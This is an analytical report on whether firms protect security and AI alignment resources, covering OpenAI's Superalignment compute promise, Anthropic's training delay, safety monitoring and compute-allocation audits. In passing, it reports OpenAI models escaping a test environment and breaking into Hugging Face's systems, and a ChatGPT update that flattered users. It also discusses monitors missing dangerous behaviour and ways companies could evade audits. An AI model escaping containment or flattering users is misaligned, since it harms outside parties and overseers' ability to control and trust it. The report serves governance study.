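New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, sets no minimum for security spending. Its rules require each firm to appoint a qualified security chief, who reports to the board in writing at least once a year. Since the department strengthened the rules in 2023, the board has had to confirm that managers have allocated enough resources to security. Each year, the firm's highest-ranking executive and its security chief must both sign a statement either certifying that the firm complied with the rules or admitting that it didn't.

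This gives a security chief some of the leverage that a drug company's qualified person has. A chief executive who rejects a request for six engineers may later have to sign a statement that depends on the work they would have done. But the penalties are smaller than the loss of a medicine's licence. In January 2025 PayPal agreed to pay the department $2 million, about what it takes in every half hour, over a leak of customers' Social Security numbers. The department said PayPal had not put qualified staff in key security jobs or trained employees properly.

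Insurers can affect a firm's security budget before any breach occurs. Many now ask whether the firm requires a second proof of identity when people log in, and may refuse cover or charge more if it doesn't. A firm that answers falsely can lose its cover. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel an Illinois electronics manufacturer's policy after a ransomware attack, because the firm had wrongly said that it used such checks widely. The manufacturer agreed to give up the policy.

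Like a drug regulator, a large customer can threaten a supplier's current sales. It can do so by making a contract depend on a security audit, but this protects spending only on the work that auditors check. In Dark Reading's *1 In 5 Companies Cutting IT Security Spending, Our Survey Finds*, Adam Ely, a former security manager at Disney, describes firms that decide to do whatever will "get through the next audit". Firms kept funding compliance because they had no choice, while some cut other security spending.

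### Microsoft's order to put security first

In 2023 hackers linked to China broke into Microsoft's cloud service and read the emails of senior American officials. A government review board reported in spring 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. The board couldn't fine Microsoft, but the government was one of its most important customers.

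In May 2024 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told employees to put security ahead of any competing priority, even if it delayed new features. Microsoft linked part of its top executives' pay to security and appointed deputy security chiefs for its product groups. In September it said that the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers were working on its security programme.

Unlike a reserved budget, a rule about priorities applies to every engineer who writes a feature, including those not paid from a security budget. But outsiders can't check whether engineers follow it, because they don't see the thousands of small choices between fixing a flaw and meeting a deadline.

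One choice became public less than three weeks after Nadella's order, when Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that regularly saved pictures of the user's screen. Researchers quickly showed that a thief could read the stored material. Microsoft then postponed the release, encrypted the data and made the feature opt-in. The order may have made the delay easier to accept, but it didn't stop the company from announcing an unsafe design.

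Microsoft had tried this before, in January 2002, when co-founder Bill Gates told staff to choose security over new features. The company stopped work on Windows for weeks to train developers and look for flaws. The 2024 review concluded that Microsoft had drifted away from that standard, much as Rasmussen expected safety campaigns to fade once firms stopped keeping them up.

### More flaws to correct in 2026

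AI has increased the work that a security budget has to cover. BCG reports that one recent model found thousands of serious flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, some of which had survived years of human review. Once an AI model has found a flaw, a security team can't put off dealing with it, because the team has to assume that an attacker with a similar model can find it too.

Suppose a team can correct 100 flaws a week and normally learns of 95. If AI raises the number it learns of to 130, the backlog grows by 30 a week and reaches 780 after six months, even if the budget stays the same. The team can correct the most dangerous flaws first, and AI may help it work faster. In the 2026 IANS survey, 91% of security chiefs expected AI to make their teams more productive. In ISG's study, 58% of respondents said their budgets were too small for AI-related risks.

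AI has also given security chiefs a new argument for money. Nick Kakolowski, research director at IANS, said that some were "using business interest in AI as a lever" to fund security work. Giving AI its own budget line seems to matter. Hinton reports that about 70% of organisations that tracked AI separately in the security budget had increased its funding, compared with 42% where AI was mixed in with other security spending and 31% where another department paid for it. A separate line may help to protect the money, or firms may create one when they have already decided to spend more.

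## Alignment resources in AI firms: what was promised and what arrived

In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems far more capable than people. Ten months later, it broke up the team leading that research. By most accounts, the team had received only a small part of the promised compute. OpenAI and Anthropic have since slowed some of their training to improve safety, although no compute pledge required them to.

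### Short of chips, with money to spare

*Understanding Anthropic* (Hobart, 2026) reports that Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew by 132%, 144% and 45% in the first three quarters of 2026, reaching $16.8 billion, about eight times its revenue in the last quarter of 2025. Mowshowitz blames the slower third quarter partly on competitors' better models, so the company faced pressure from rivals as well as a shortage of chips.

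The technology analyst Nick Patience cites a November 2026 survey by the research firm Futurum in which 62% of companies using Claude said that usage limits or capacity caps had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Google's Gemini. Some of these customers may have bought too small a plan, but the gap suggests that Anthropic was shorter of chips than its rivals.

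Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool". The company's accounts allow a rough estimate of how much revenue it could gain by moving compute from research to customers. Revenue was about $16 billion in the first half of 2026. Anthropic spent less than a third of its $8.9 billion compute bill on serving customers, Downing reports, so each dollar of that compute brought in more than five dollars of revenue. If Anthropic could sell extra capacity at the same rate, moving $100 million of compute from research to customers would bring in over $500 million. The real gain would be smaller, because many customers who reach a limit pay a fixed subscription and would not immediately pay more for a higher limit. But revenue from customers appears in the same quarter's accounts, while the benefits of alignment research may take years.

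The supply of chips can also change quickly. *Anthropic, Amended*, from the investor newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), describes two agreements with SpaceX that will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. From early 2027, either side can give 90 days' notice to end them. Three months of this capacity would cost more than Anthropic spent on all its compute in the second quarter of 2026, which Forlini puts at $5.6 billion. A company that could lose so much capacity in three months has good reason to revise its allocations often, which makes it hard to guarantee a research team compute for four years.

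### A promise of 20%

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023 and gave it four years to work out how to control AI much smarter than any human. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, an alignment researcher. The company promised to use "20% of the compute we've secured to date" on the problem over that period.

This was a fixed amount, although many people took it for a share of all the company's future compute. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in January 2026 that the company's compute, measured by the electricity it needs, had grown from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 figure is 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2% of the 2025 figure. This comparison is rough, since "secured" could include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. Even so, the company could have kept its promise in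 full and still been using only a few percent of its compute on the problem two years later.

The schedule was also unclear. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites one person familiar with the team's work, who said OpenAI never explained how it would calculate the 20%. The source gave several possible readings. The table shows what each would mean if OpenAI had secured compute equal to 100,000 chips by July 2023.

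| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total chip-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| 5% every year | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| 1% for three years, then the rest | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 17,000 | 20,000 |

A promise that delays most of the chips until the fourth year is almost useless to researchers in the first. They would have to plan experiments without knowing whether they would ever get the chips, and they couldn't prove that OpenAI had broken the promise until July 2027.

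### What the team received

Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never got anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team got its chips through the company's regular compute budget, which managers reviewed every quarter. Between reviews, researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute. Kahn's sources said that OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, they said, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, helped make the decisions.

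The team still produced research. In December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, as people might one day have to supervise AI more capable than themselves. But one source said the shortage of compute had kept the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas.

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the New Yorker in 2026 that, according to four people who had worked on the team or closely with it, the team had received between 1% and 2% of OpenAI's compute. One researcher said that most of this was on the company's oldest machines.

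This percentage may refer to a larger total than the one in the promise. If OpenAI's compute had doubled since July 2023, 1–2% of the new total would equal 2–4% of the old one. That is far below 20% and slightly below even 5% a year, but it would be more than enough if we read the promise as letting OpenAI provide most of the chips at the end.

Nearly all this testimony is anonymous. Kahn's sources feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, and may have had grievances. Some may also have spoken to the New Yorker, so the two articles may not be fully independent. However, Leike wrote under his own name that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. When it later defended its record, it disputed which work the promise covered but gave no figure for the team. The evidence that the team received far less than 20% is therefore strong, but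 the exact figure is less certain.

The refused requests show that the team wanted more compute than it had. OpenAI's leaders may still have had good reasons for some refusals. A new team of about 25 people might not have used a fifth of the company's compute well in its first few months, and some of its proposals may have been weak.

### Sutskever loses his influence

In November 2023 Sutskever and other members of OpenAI's board voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within days. Sutskever left the board and, according to Kahn's sources, never returned to work or took any further part in running the team.

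Five of the sources said the team's compute problems got worse after this. They thought Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to secure its chips. This fits Scharfstein and Stein's theory that budgets inside a firm depend partly on each manager's bargaining power. One source disputed the five sources' account and said the problems had existed from the start.

Both accounts could be true, since a team can start with too little and then get even less. OpenAI's unclear schedule supports the dissenting source, because it left the team without a definite claim to any chips even while Sutskever was on the board. In mid-November 2023, shortly before the board fired Altman, OpenAI stopped accepting new paying ChatGPT subscribers for about a month because it lacked the capacity to serve them. This general shortage might have left the team with less compute that winter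 even if Sutskever had kept his influence.

A better-connected leader could have protected the team if the board dispute caused the shortage. But if the shortage was there from the start, the team needed a written schedule and someone outside management to enforce it.

Sutskever and Leike announced they were leaving in the same week in May 2024. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining staff that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, replied that safety work had to keep pace with each new model. They emphasised rigorous testing of models in development over theoretical work on future ones.

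*Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports staffing estimates from Daniel Kokotajlo, who left the company in April 2024. He estimated that about 30 people at OpenAI had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work, and that about 16 of them remained by August. Kokotajlo also said that some members of the former Superalignment team had joined other teams where they could work on similar projects, so OpenAI had not abandoned all of their research.

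Departures like these may deter a firm from breaking promises, especially if those who leave warn future recruits. OpenAI's exit agreements made such warnings less likely. According to Kahn, departing employees could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign or if they criticised the company. After the news site Vox reported these terms, Altman said that he had not known about the provision, that the company had never enforced it and that it was changing the paperwork.

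### Safety in general, or superintelligence in particular?

In the summer of 2024, a group of US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour its promise. The company replied that it was continuing to do so and that it had always intended the 20% for safety efforts across the company, not just one team.

The 2023 announcement partly supports this. In it, OpenAI said it expected many teams to contribute to the research. But it also said it was starting a new team and dedicating the compute to "this effort", so the Superalignment researchers had good reason to expect much of the compute.

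OpenAI's reply to the senators also broadened the purpose of the promise. The announcement was about aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, while the reply referred to "AI safety", which could include preventing the current version of ChatGPT from explaining how to make a bomb. Suppose OpenAI promised 20,000 chips, gave 2,000 to research on superintelligence and used 18,000 to make its current products safer. It would have kept the promise in its reply but delivered only a tenth of what it promised in the announcement.

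Work on current products can be as valuable as research on future systems, and some of it helps with both. But many firms would pay to prevent embarrassing chatbot answers even without a promise to fund safety. If OpenAI counted work that it would have done without its promise, the promise added less than the full 20%. Figures for each project would show how much of the work was new.

### Teams that joined other teams

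OpenAI has since dissolved two other teams whose names suggest similar work. The AGI Readiness team advised the company on how prepared it and the rest of the world were for AGI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024, saying he wanted to publish more freely. He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading AI developer was ready for AGI. OpenAI moved the team's economists to a group under its chief economist and spread the other members among several teams.

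OpenAI formed its Mission Alignment team in September 2024. The team's six or seven members explained the company's mission to employees and the public. OpenAI disbanded the team in February 2026 and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, chief futurist. The company said the other members had moved to similar work elsewhere in OpenAI.

OpenAI had not publicly promised either team a share of its compute, as it had with Superalignment, and their work on policy and communication needed few chips. It would therefore be misleading to count these cases as further breaches of the same promise. The reorganisations suggest that a separate team at OpenAI can be short-lived, but they provide little evidence about whether reserved compute survives.

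Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023. Most members moved to the generative AI product group, and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said they would continue to support responsible AI work across the company. The move may have made their work more useful, because a researcher who finds a flaw can raise it directly with the engineer responsible. But a researcher whose manager's main job is to launch products may find it harder to spend six months on a problem that would delay a launch.

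At xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, the dispute was over whether the company needs a separate safety department. In February 2026 a former employee told The Verge that safety was a "dead org" at the company, and Musk replied that safety was everyone's job. By Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning, making it everyone's job could work only if Musk rewarded engineers as much for preventing harm as for releasing features.

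Google DeepMind is a more encouraging case. In 2024 its AGI safety and alignment researchers reported that their team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% by August 2024, nearly doubling in size. But headcount doesn't show how much compute each researcher could use, and capability teams may have grown just as fast. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* puts safety's share of the company's compute at 6%.

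### OpenAI's pause and the price of monitoring

In August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards an AI model for good results, for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. The company used the time to strengthen its research systems and test them for weaknesses. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that it also put its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

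Two events had prompted the pause. In July, OpenAI models escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. On 7 August, an unreleased model called Astra did so well in internal tests that OpenAI could not rule out that it had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability defined in the company's safety rules.

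The pause shows that an AI company will sometimes give up training time during a race. But it followed an embarrassing incident, much as security spending often follows a breach, so it doesn't show how the company would treat a less visible danger. Pausing training also doesn't necessarily give alignment researchers more chips, because OpenAI could use them for safety tests, other research or customers.

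OpenAI's new monitoring system for its riskiest work adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covers, and the company said it would not pass this cost on to customers. This percentage applies to a different total from the one in the 2023 promise. If the system covers a tenth of OpenAI's compute, monitoring uses about 2% of the new total. If it covers everything, monitoring uses about 17%, because work that previously needed 100 chips then needs 120, including 20 for monitoring.

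Monitoring has an advantage that the Superalignment team lacked. If OpenAI monitors all of its risky work, doubling that work requires doubling the compute for monitoring, so the share of compute that goes to monitoring doesn't shrink as the work grows. Researchers who want to train a new model also have a reason to support funding for monitoring if the company won't let them train without it.

The weak point is the definition of risky work. A manager who needs chips urgently could decide that an experiment doesn't need monitoring, or that a less thorough monitor that uses less compute is good enough. The second decision might be sensible, since a more efficient monitor could provide the same protection for half the compute. A fall in overhead from 20% to 10% could therefore mean that monitoring has become more efficient or that protection has weakened, and the only way to tell is to test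 how often the monitor misses dangerous behaviour.

Monitoring also can't replace alignment research, which is meant to produce models that wouldn't do the harmful things monitoring is meant to catch. If a firm has a fixed safety budget, more monitoring could crowd out research, just as processing more reports can crowd out analysis in a drug safety department.

### Anthropic drops a promise, then delays a model

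When OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said it saw no need to slow down. Its position had already changed once that year. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. The promise concerned time rather than compute, but keeping it could have required the company to give up its competitive position.

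In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training regardless of what other companies did. Under the new policy, it would consider a delay if it was ahead of its competitors and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. It also promised to publish goals for its safety work and regular reports on the risks of its models. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time that Anthropic wouldn't help anyone by stopping training while others continued.

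Kaplan's argument is serious. If Anthropic stopped for a year and a less careful company took its place, the world might be no safer. But this would have been equally true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise, and a promise to stop matters most when competitors are close. Anthropic did at least announce the change openly, so employees and customers could judge it.

Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, put off training the company's next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the decision. Five weeks before the announcement, Mowshowitz had concluded from the October 2026 prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down on its own.

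Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next frontier Claude model, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, from November to January. It also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that make its models more powerful to alignment and related projects, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. They had worked on pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models).

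Observers disagree about how much the delay matters. Amodei called it "very substantial" in a race where American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5–7% of the six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, points out that Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. A training run that starts later can also use any improvements the company has found by then.

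The two estimates measure different things, so both could be right. Anthropic could lose an important lead over a competitor through a six-week delay that hardly changes when someone builds a dangerous model. The AI Futures Project favours a much longer slowdown, so it might be inclined to see small measures as inadequate, but it also says that its model probably understates the effect slightly. It expected a larger effect from another of Amodei's measures, a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model to help build the next one. The group estimated that if the company kept this up throughout the period of fastest progress, AI would take over AI research about two weeks later than otherwise, and nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

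The effect on alignment research depends more on how long the reassigned people stay than on the delay. If 100 people work on alignment for six weeks and then return to their old teams, they contribute about 12 person-years of work, compared with 200 if they stay for two years. Their skills were useful in both fields, so Anthropic could move them quickly, and could move them back just as quickly when a competitor released a better model.

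The delay may also have hurt Anthropic's business less than its length suggests. Anthropic can move compute between uses, so chips meant for the new model could serve customers whose work was being slowed by usage limits. For the same reason, a delay in training doesn't necessarily give alignment researchers more compute.

### Why a company might slow down without having promised to

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) partly explains Anthropic's conduct by its effect on recruitment. He writes that many people joined the company because of some responsible practice it was known for. He asks new recruits to give this reason to the companies they turned down, and says that those companies then often become more interested in the practice. He also claims that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission.

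If this is right, Anthropic has a commercial reason to protect its safety work, because neglecting it would make good researchers harder to hire. In terms of Gibbons and Henderson's formula, a reputation for safety raises the value of keeping a promise. But Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, and the argument works only for practices that recruits can see. A visible delay in training may attract more recruits than a reserved block of chips whose use nobody outside the company can check.

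Reserving resources may not be enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argued that companies also had to slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that risk prevention could keep up. Suppose an alignment problem takes four three-month experiments, each of which depends on the result of the one before. If a dangerous model will arrive in nine months, giving the researchers twice as many chips won't help unless it makes each experiment faster, but delaying the model by three months would give them time to finish.

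He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were then too weak to show the behaviour that worries alignment researchers, such as serious deception. He argued that today's models are much better subjects for study. This makes alignment compute more valuable in late 2026 than it was when OpenAI made its promise. But the same argument for waiting can apply every year, since next year's models will probably be even better subjects. By then, there may be less time to use what researchers learn.

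### Safety work that products need

The record so far suggests that safety work lasts longer when a company needs it to release or run its products. OpenAI refused compute for long-range research on superintelligence in 2023 and 2024, but in 2026 it accepted a 20% overhead for monitoring models it was already using. Timing may also explain the difference, because by 2026 the models were more dangerous and one had caused a public incident. A Superalignment team with the same promise might have received more compute in 2026 than in 2023.

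The method that made ChatGPT possible is better evidence. In 2017, researchers including Leike, Amodei and Paul Christiano published a way to train AI systems using people's judgements of which of two results was better. They wanted to teach machines goals that are hard to write down as rules. OpenAI later used the method to make language models follow instructions, and released ChatGPT in November 2022. AI companies now pay for this kind of training because customers won't use a chatbot that ignores their instructions. Goldman notes that researchers working on the safety of future AI have produced some of the most effective ways to control today's models.

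Commercial use can also change what a safety method does. In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw a ChatGPT update that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company explained that its training had given weight to users' thumbs-up ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Training on human ratings was invented to teach AI what people want, but in this case it taught the model to please them, partly because the easiest ratings to collect measured how pleased people were. Secure funding alone did not keep the method to its original purpose.

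Some safety work can never rely on customers for support. When chips are scarce, a product team has much more reason to give up some of its own for an engineer who makes the model better at refusing dangerous requests than for a researcher who shows that it might deceive its developers in rare circumstances. The engineer is improving the product, while the researcher's findings may give the company a reason not to release it.

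Safety work inside a product team is also harder to track from outside. When OpenAI broke up the Superalignment team, journalists and senators asked questions. A product team that cuts its safety testing from six weeks to two doesn't have to announce it, and outsiders may never find out. Safety work may therefore seem to last longer there partly because cuts go unnoticed.

Even if operational safety work lasts longer, it can depend on separate research that started years earlier. ChatGPT came out five years after the 2017 paper, so nobody could have used it to justify the original experiments. If an AI company funds only the safety work that its current products need, it may have plenty of compute for monitoring its future models but no better methods for aligning them.

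## Whether a reserved share of compute can be measured and enforced

Anthropic estimates that about 6% of its AI research and development compute went to safety work in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) adds that AI-driven research used about 12% of the same total. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company has kept a promise to reserve compute for safety unless it publishes figures like these.

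Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). An auditor can count chip-hours more easily than hours of careful thought, but also has to decide which chip-hours went to safety.

### One week in July

Safety's share of compute can change even when the safety team's own compute stays the same. Suppose a lab uses 100 units of compute on capability experiments and ten on safety, which gives safety 9% of the total. If the lab then starts a large training run that uses another 60 units, safety's share falls to 6%. A figure for one week should therefore be read alongside other figures, and Anthropic expects its numbers to shift if companies agree to slow down.

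Compute records avoid two problems that arise when outsiders estimate safety's share of a company's research from its publications. A commenter on one such estimate, *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, objected that AI companies keep most of their capability research on language models secret, which makes safety look like a larger part of their work than it is. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of ordinary science, which makes safety look smaller there.

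Compute is a poor measure of effort. A researcher who spends a month reading a model's answers for signs of deception uses almost no compute, while a colleague can use thousands of chips over a weekend to repeat an old experiment on a bigger model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a project in which AI agents looked for ways to let a weaker model supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of compute. Their result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and the scoring method.

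For comparison, Forlini's figure for Anthropic's compute bill in the second quarter of 2026 works out at about $430 million a week. Over two-thirds of the bill is not spent on serving customers. If all of that is research and development, 6% of it is at least $17 million a week, enough for about 900 projects of that size. The cheap project may have been worth more than many expensive ones, but it would make up very little of the safety share.

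### Work with two purposes

Some research makes a model both safer and more capable. Training a model not to cheat on coding tests makes it more honest and better at writing code. Researchers who trace a dangerous answer to its source inside the model may also learn how to correct its arithmetic mistakes. The training method behind ChatGPT began as safety research.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that assessed Anthropic's training delay, has proposed a strict rule for such cases. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) classifies any work that improves a model's capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety. All three examples would fall into that category.

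Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, explain why a definition might lean this way. They want one that meets three conditions:

- Limiting the compute spent on capability work should substantially slow AI progress.
- This should remain true when companies redescribe their work to avoid the limit.
- Reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given activity.

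They point out that a company could meet all three by calling everything it does capability work. They reject this because it would leave no compute free for safety research, and because they think giving outsiders access to AI models spreads power and information. When in doubt, they would rather count harmless work as capability research than let capability research pass as something else. They also ignore activities that use very little compute.

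This preference suits a cap on capability research better than a reserve for alignment. Suppose a company has ten alignment projects of equal size, six of which would also make its models more useful. Under the strict rule, the reserve covers only the other four. The six have to compete with capability research for chips, even though they may include the best alignment work. A looser rule would cover all ten, but would also let in a capability project whose proposal merely mentioned safety. Westover and Sheffield suggest that if their definition proves hard to apply, it could be simplified by dropping the exemption for narrow safety work. That might be acceptable for a cap, but a reserve would then exclude safety work it is meant to protect.

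Safeguard classifiers, which are models that check whether customers are trying to misuse an AI system, raise a similar question. They prevent harm, but they run alongside the product and may teach researchers nothing about alignment. In a blog version of the same proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) give these classifiers a separate line in two invented examples of what a company might disclose. The second example shows the company after it has moved compute away from capability research.

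| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research, including customer use that feeds into training | 66% | 20% |
| Research with little effect on capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

If only the second line counts as safety research, its share of all research compute in the first column is 4/70, or about 6%. Adding the classifiers to both the safety total and the research total raises the share to 8/74, or about 11%, so a company could nearly double its safety share by changing the definition.

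In the second column, safety research gets 11/31 of research compute, or about 35%. If the company had instead cut capability research to 20% and given all the freed compute to customers, leaving safety research at 4%, safety's share would still have risen to 4/24, or about 17%. A company can therefore meet a minimum share of research compute by doing less capability research, which may make the world safer but doesn't give alignment researchers any more chips.

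### How an audit would work

Dean and Larsen set out four steps for an audited disclosure.

1. The company logs every job that runs on its chips. For a research job, it records who owns the job, the type of chip, the time, the code and data, and which AI agent started the job, if one did. For customer use, it records the customer's access key, the model and the amount of text, and whether any of it feeds into training.
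2. It converts different chips into a common unit, such as the equivalent of Nvidia's H100, and estimates how much of its compute is idle. People and AI models then sort the jobs into capability work and everything else.
3. It publishes the result, perhaps every two weeks. The disclosure gives the conversion rates, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes about 30 projects from outside the capability category, picked at random, with larger projects more likely to be picked.
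4. An independent auditor checks the disclosure.

The conversion in the second step matters because companies own chips of very different ages. If a company with 100 chips gives safety researchers the 20 oldest, and each of the other 80 does four times as much work as an old one, the researchers have 20% of the chips but only about 6% of the computing power.

A report every two weeks would also make it hard to hide a one-month shortfall in an annual figure. A company that took its alignment team's chips before a launch would have to disclose the drop while the launch was still in the news.

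The random sample can catch mislabelled work with little effort. If 10% of the compute outside the capability category belongs in it, 30 independent draws have about a 96% chance of picking at least one mislabelled project. If only 2% is mislabelled, the chance is about 45%. The real chances of detection are lower, because readers would have to recognise the mislabelling from the company's own description.

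Dean and Larsen want companies to publish these figures where false statements carry penalties. They suggest starting with the safety framework that California already requires, then moving to financial reports or a dedicated regulation. They expect a chief executive who could be held liable for the numbers to have them checked internally first. This is plausible, since New York requires signed statements from banks' security chiefs for the same reason.

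### Ways around the audit

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) says an auditor has to confirm both that the chips it can see are doing what the company says and that the company isn't using other chips elsewhere. A company might, for example, rent capacity through a partner, or do research with a competitor's publicly available model and use the results internally.

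Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, partly because a slowdown would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They worry most about outside compute and mislabelled capability work, because both can happen without anyone deliberately lying. An engineer who sincerely thinks her project is mostly about safety will label it that way, and her manager has no reason to argue. A company's disclosure might also be wrong because executives lie, or because staff conceal something from them.

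Dean and Larsen estimate that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to evade the rules. They published the proposal quickly and said they weren't very confident in any particular detail. If the 6% refers to a company's total compute, the audit could show that capability research had fallen from 66% of compute to about 20%. But it would be too imprecise to protect a safety team's 4% share, because the possible error would be larger than the share itself.

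A fixed amount of reserved compute is easier to check than a share. If a company promises its alignment team 20,000 H100s, an auditor can inspect those chips and the jobs running on them without knowing what else the company owns. If it promises 10% of its compute, the auditor has to find all of the company's compute. A company with 100,000 chips that hides 20,000 of them can appear to keep that promise by reserving 8,000 instead of 10,000. But a fixed amount becomes a smaller share as the company grows, so it may need to be renegotiated every few months.

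### Who could hold the lock

An audit can reveal that a company has taken its alignment team's chips, but someone else has to make it give them back.

Anthropic has a body that might do this, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. It was set up to choose a majority of the directors. Directors can replace a chief executive who breaks a promise, but they don't schedule computing jobs and they depend on managers for information, so the trust has only indirect influence over how compute is used. Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the vote, which helps them resist shareholders who would rather sell the safety team's compute to customers. It also means that outside shareholders can't outvote the founders if the founders themselves want that compute for other uses.

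Anthropic plans to bring in people from several independent organisations to verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as compute allocation, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Amodei said in November 2026 that the company had begun working with them, and that a White House agreement with the industry had recommended similar steps elsewhere.

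An earlier review shows how much outsiders can learn. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the evaluation group METR studied Anthropic's internal data from mid-August to late October and interviewed staff. METR concluded that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The finding was awkward for Anthropic because its chief executive was calling for a slowdown. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models. It also reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that other developers could benefit from it.

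That may be a good reason for secrecy, and a compute disclosure should reveal less than research results would. But evaluators who come by invitation need the company's goodwill to stay, and they have no power over the schedule. If an embedded evaluator finds that alignment researchers got 2% of the compute in a month when they were due 10%, she can only tell people.

### What the law requires

The law could give an evaluator's findings more force. The nearest thing to a duty to provide resources is in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree that their management will oversee the allocation of "appropriate" resources, including staff, money, information and computing power, to the people responsible for managing severe risks.

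Legal texts rarely mention compute. But "appropriate" is as open to argument as the requirement that drug companies employ "sufficient" staff, and inspectors have had years to work out what "sufficient" means in a drug safety department. The duty is also tied to managing the risks of a company's models, so a company could meet it with a well-equipped team that tests each new model and still give nothing to research on aligning much more capable ones.

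American state laws rely mainly on disclosure. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The Illinois law, signed in July 2026, is the first to require annual independent audits, which start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. None of these laws requires a minimum amount of money, staff or compute for safety. An auditor can check whether a company followed its framework, so writing a compute reserve into the framework would make the reserve easier to enforce. Companies that expect this may prefer to leave the number out.

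Amodei's outline for a federal law has five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and a slower pace at the frontier. It doesn't include a minimum share of compute for safety research, although the government might enforce the last two principles partly by limiting how companies use compute.

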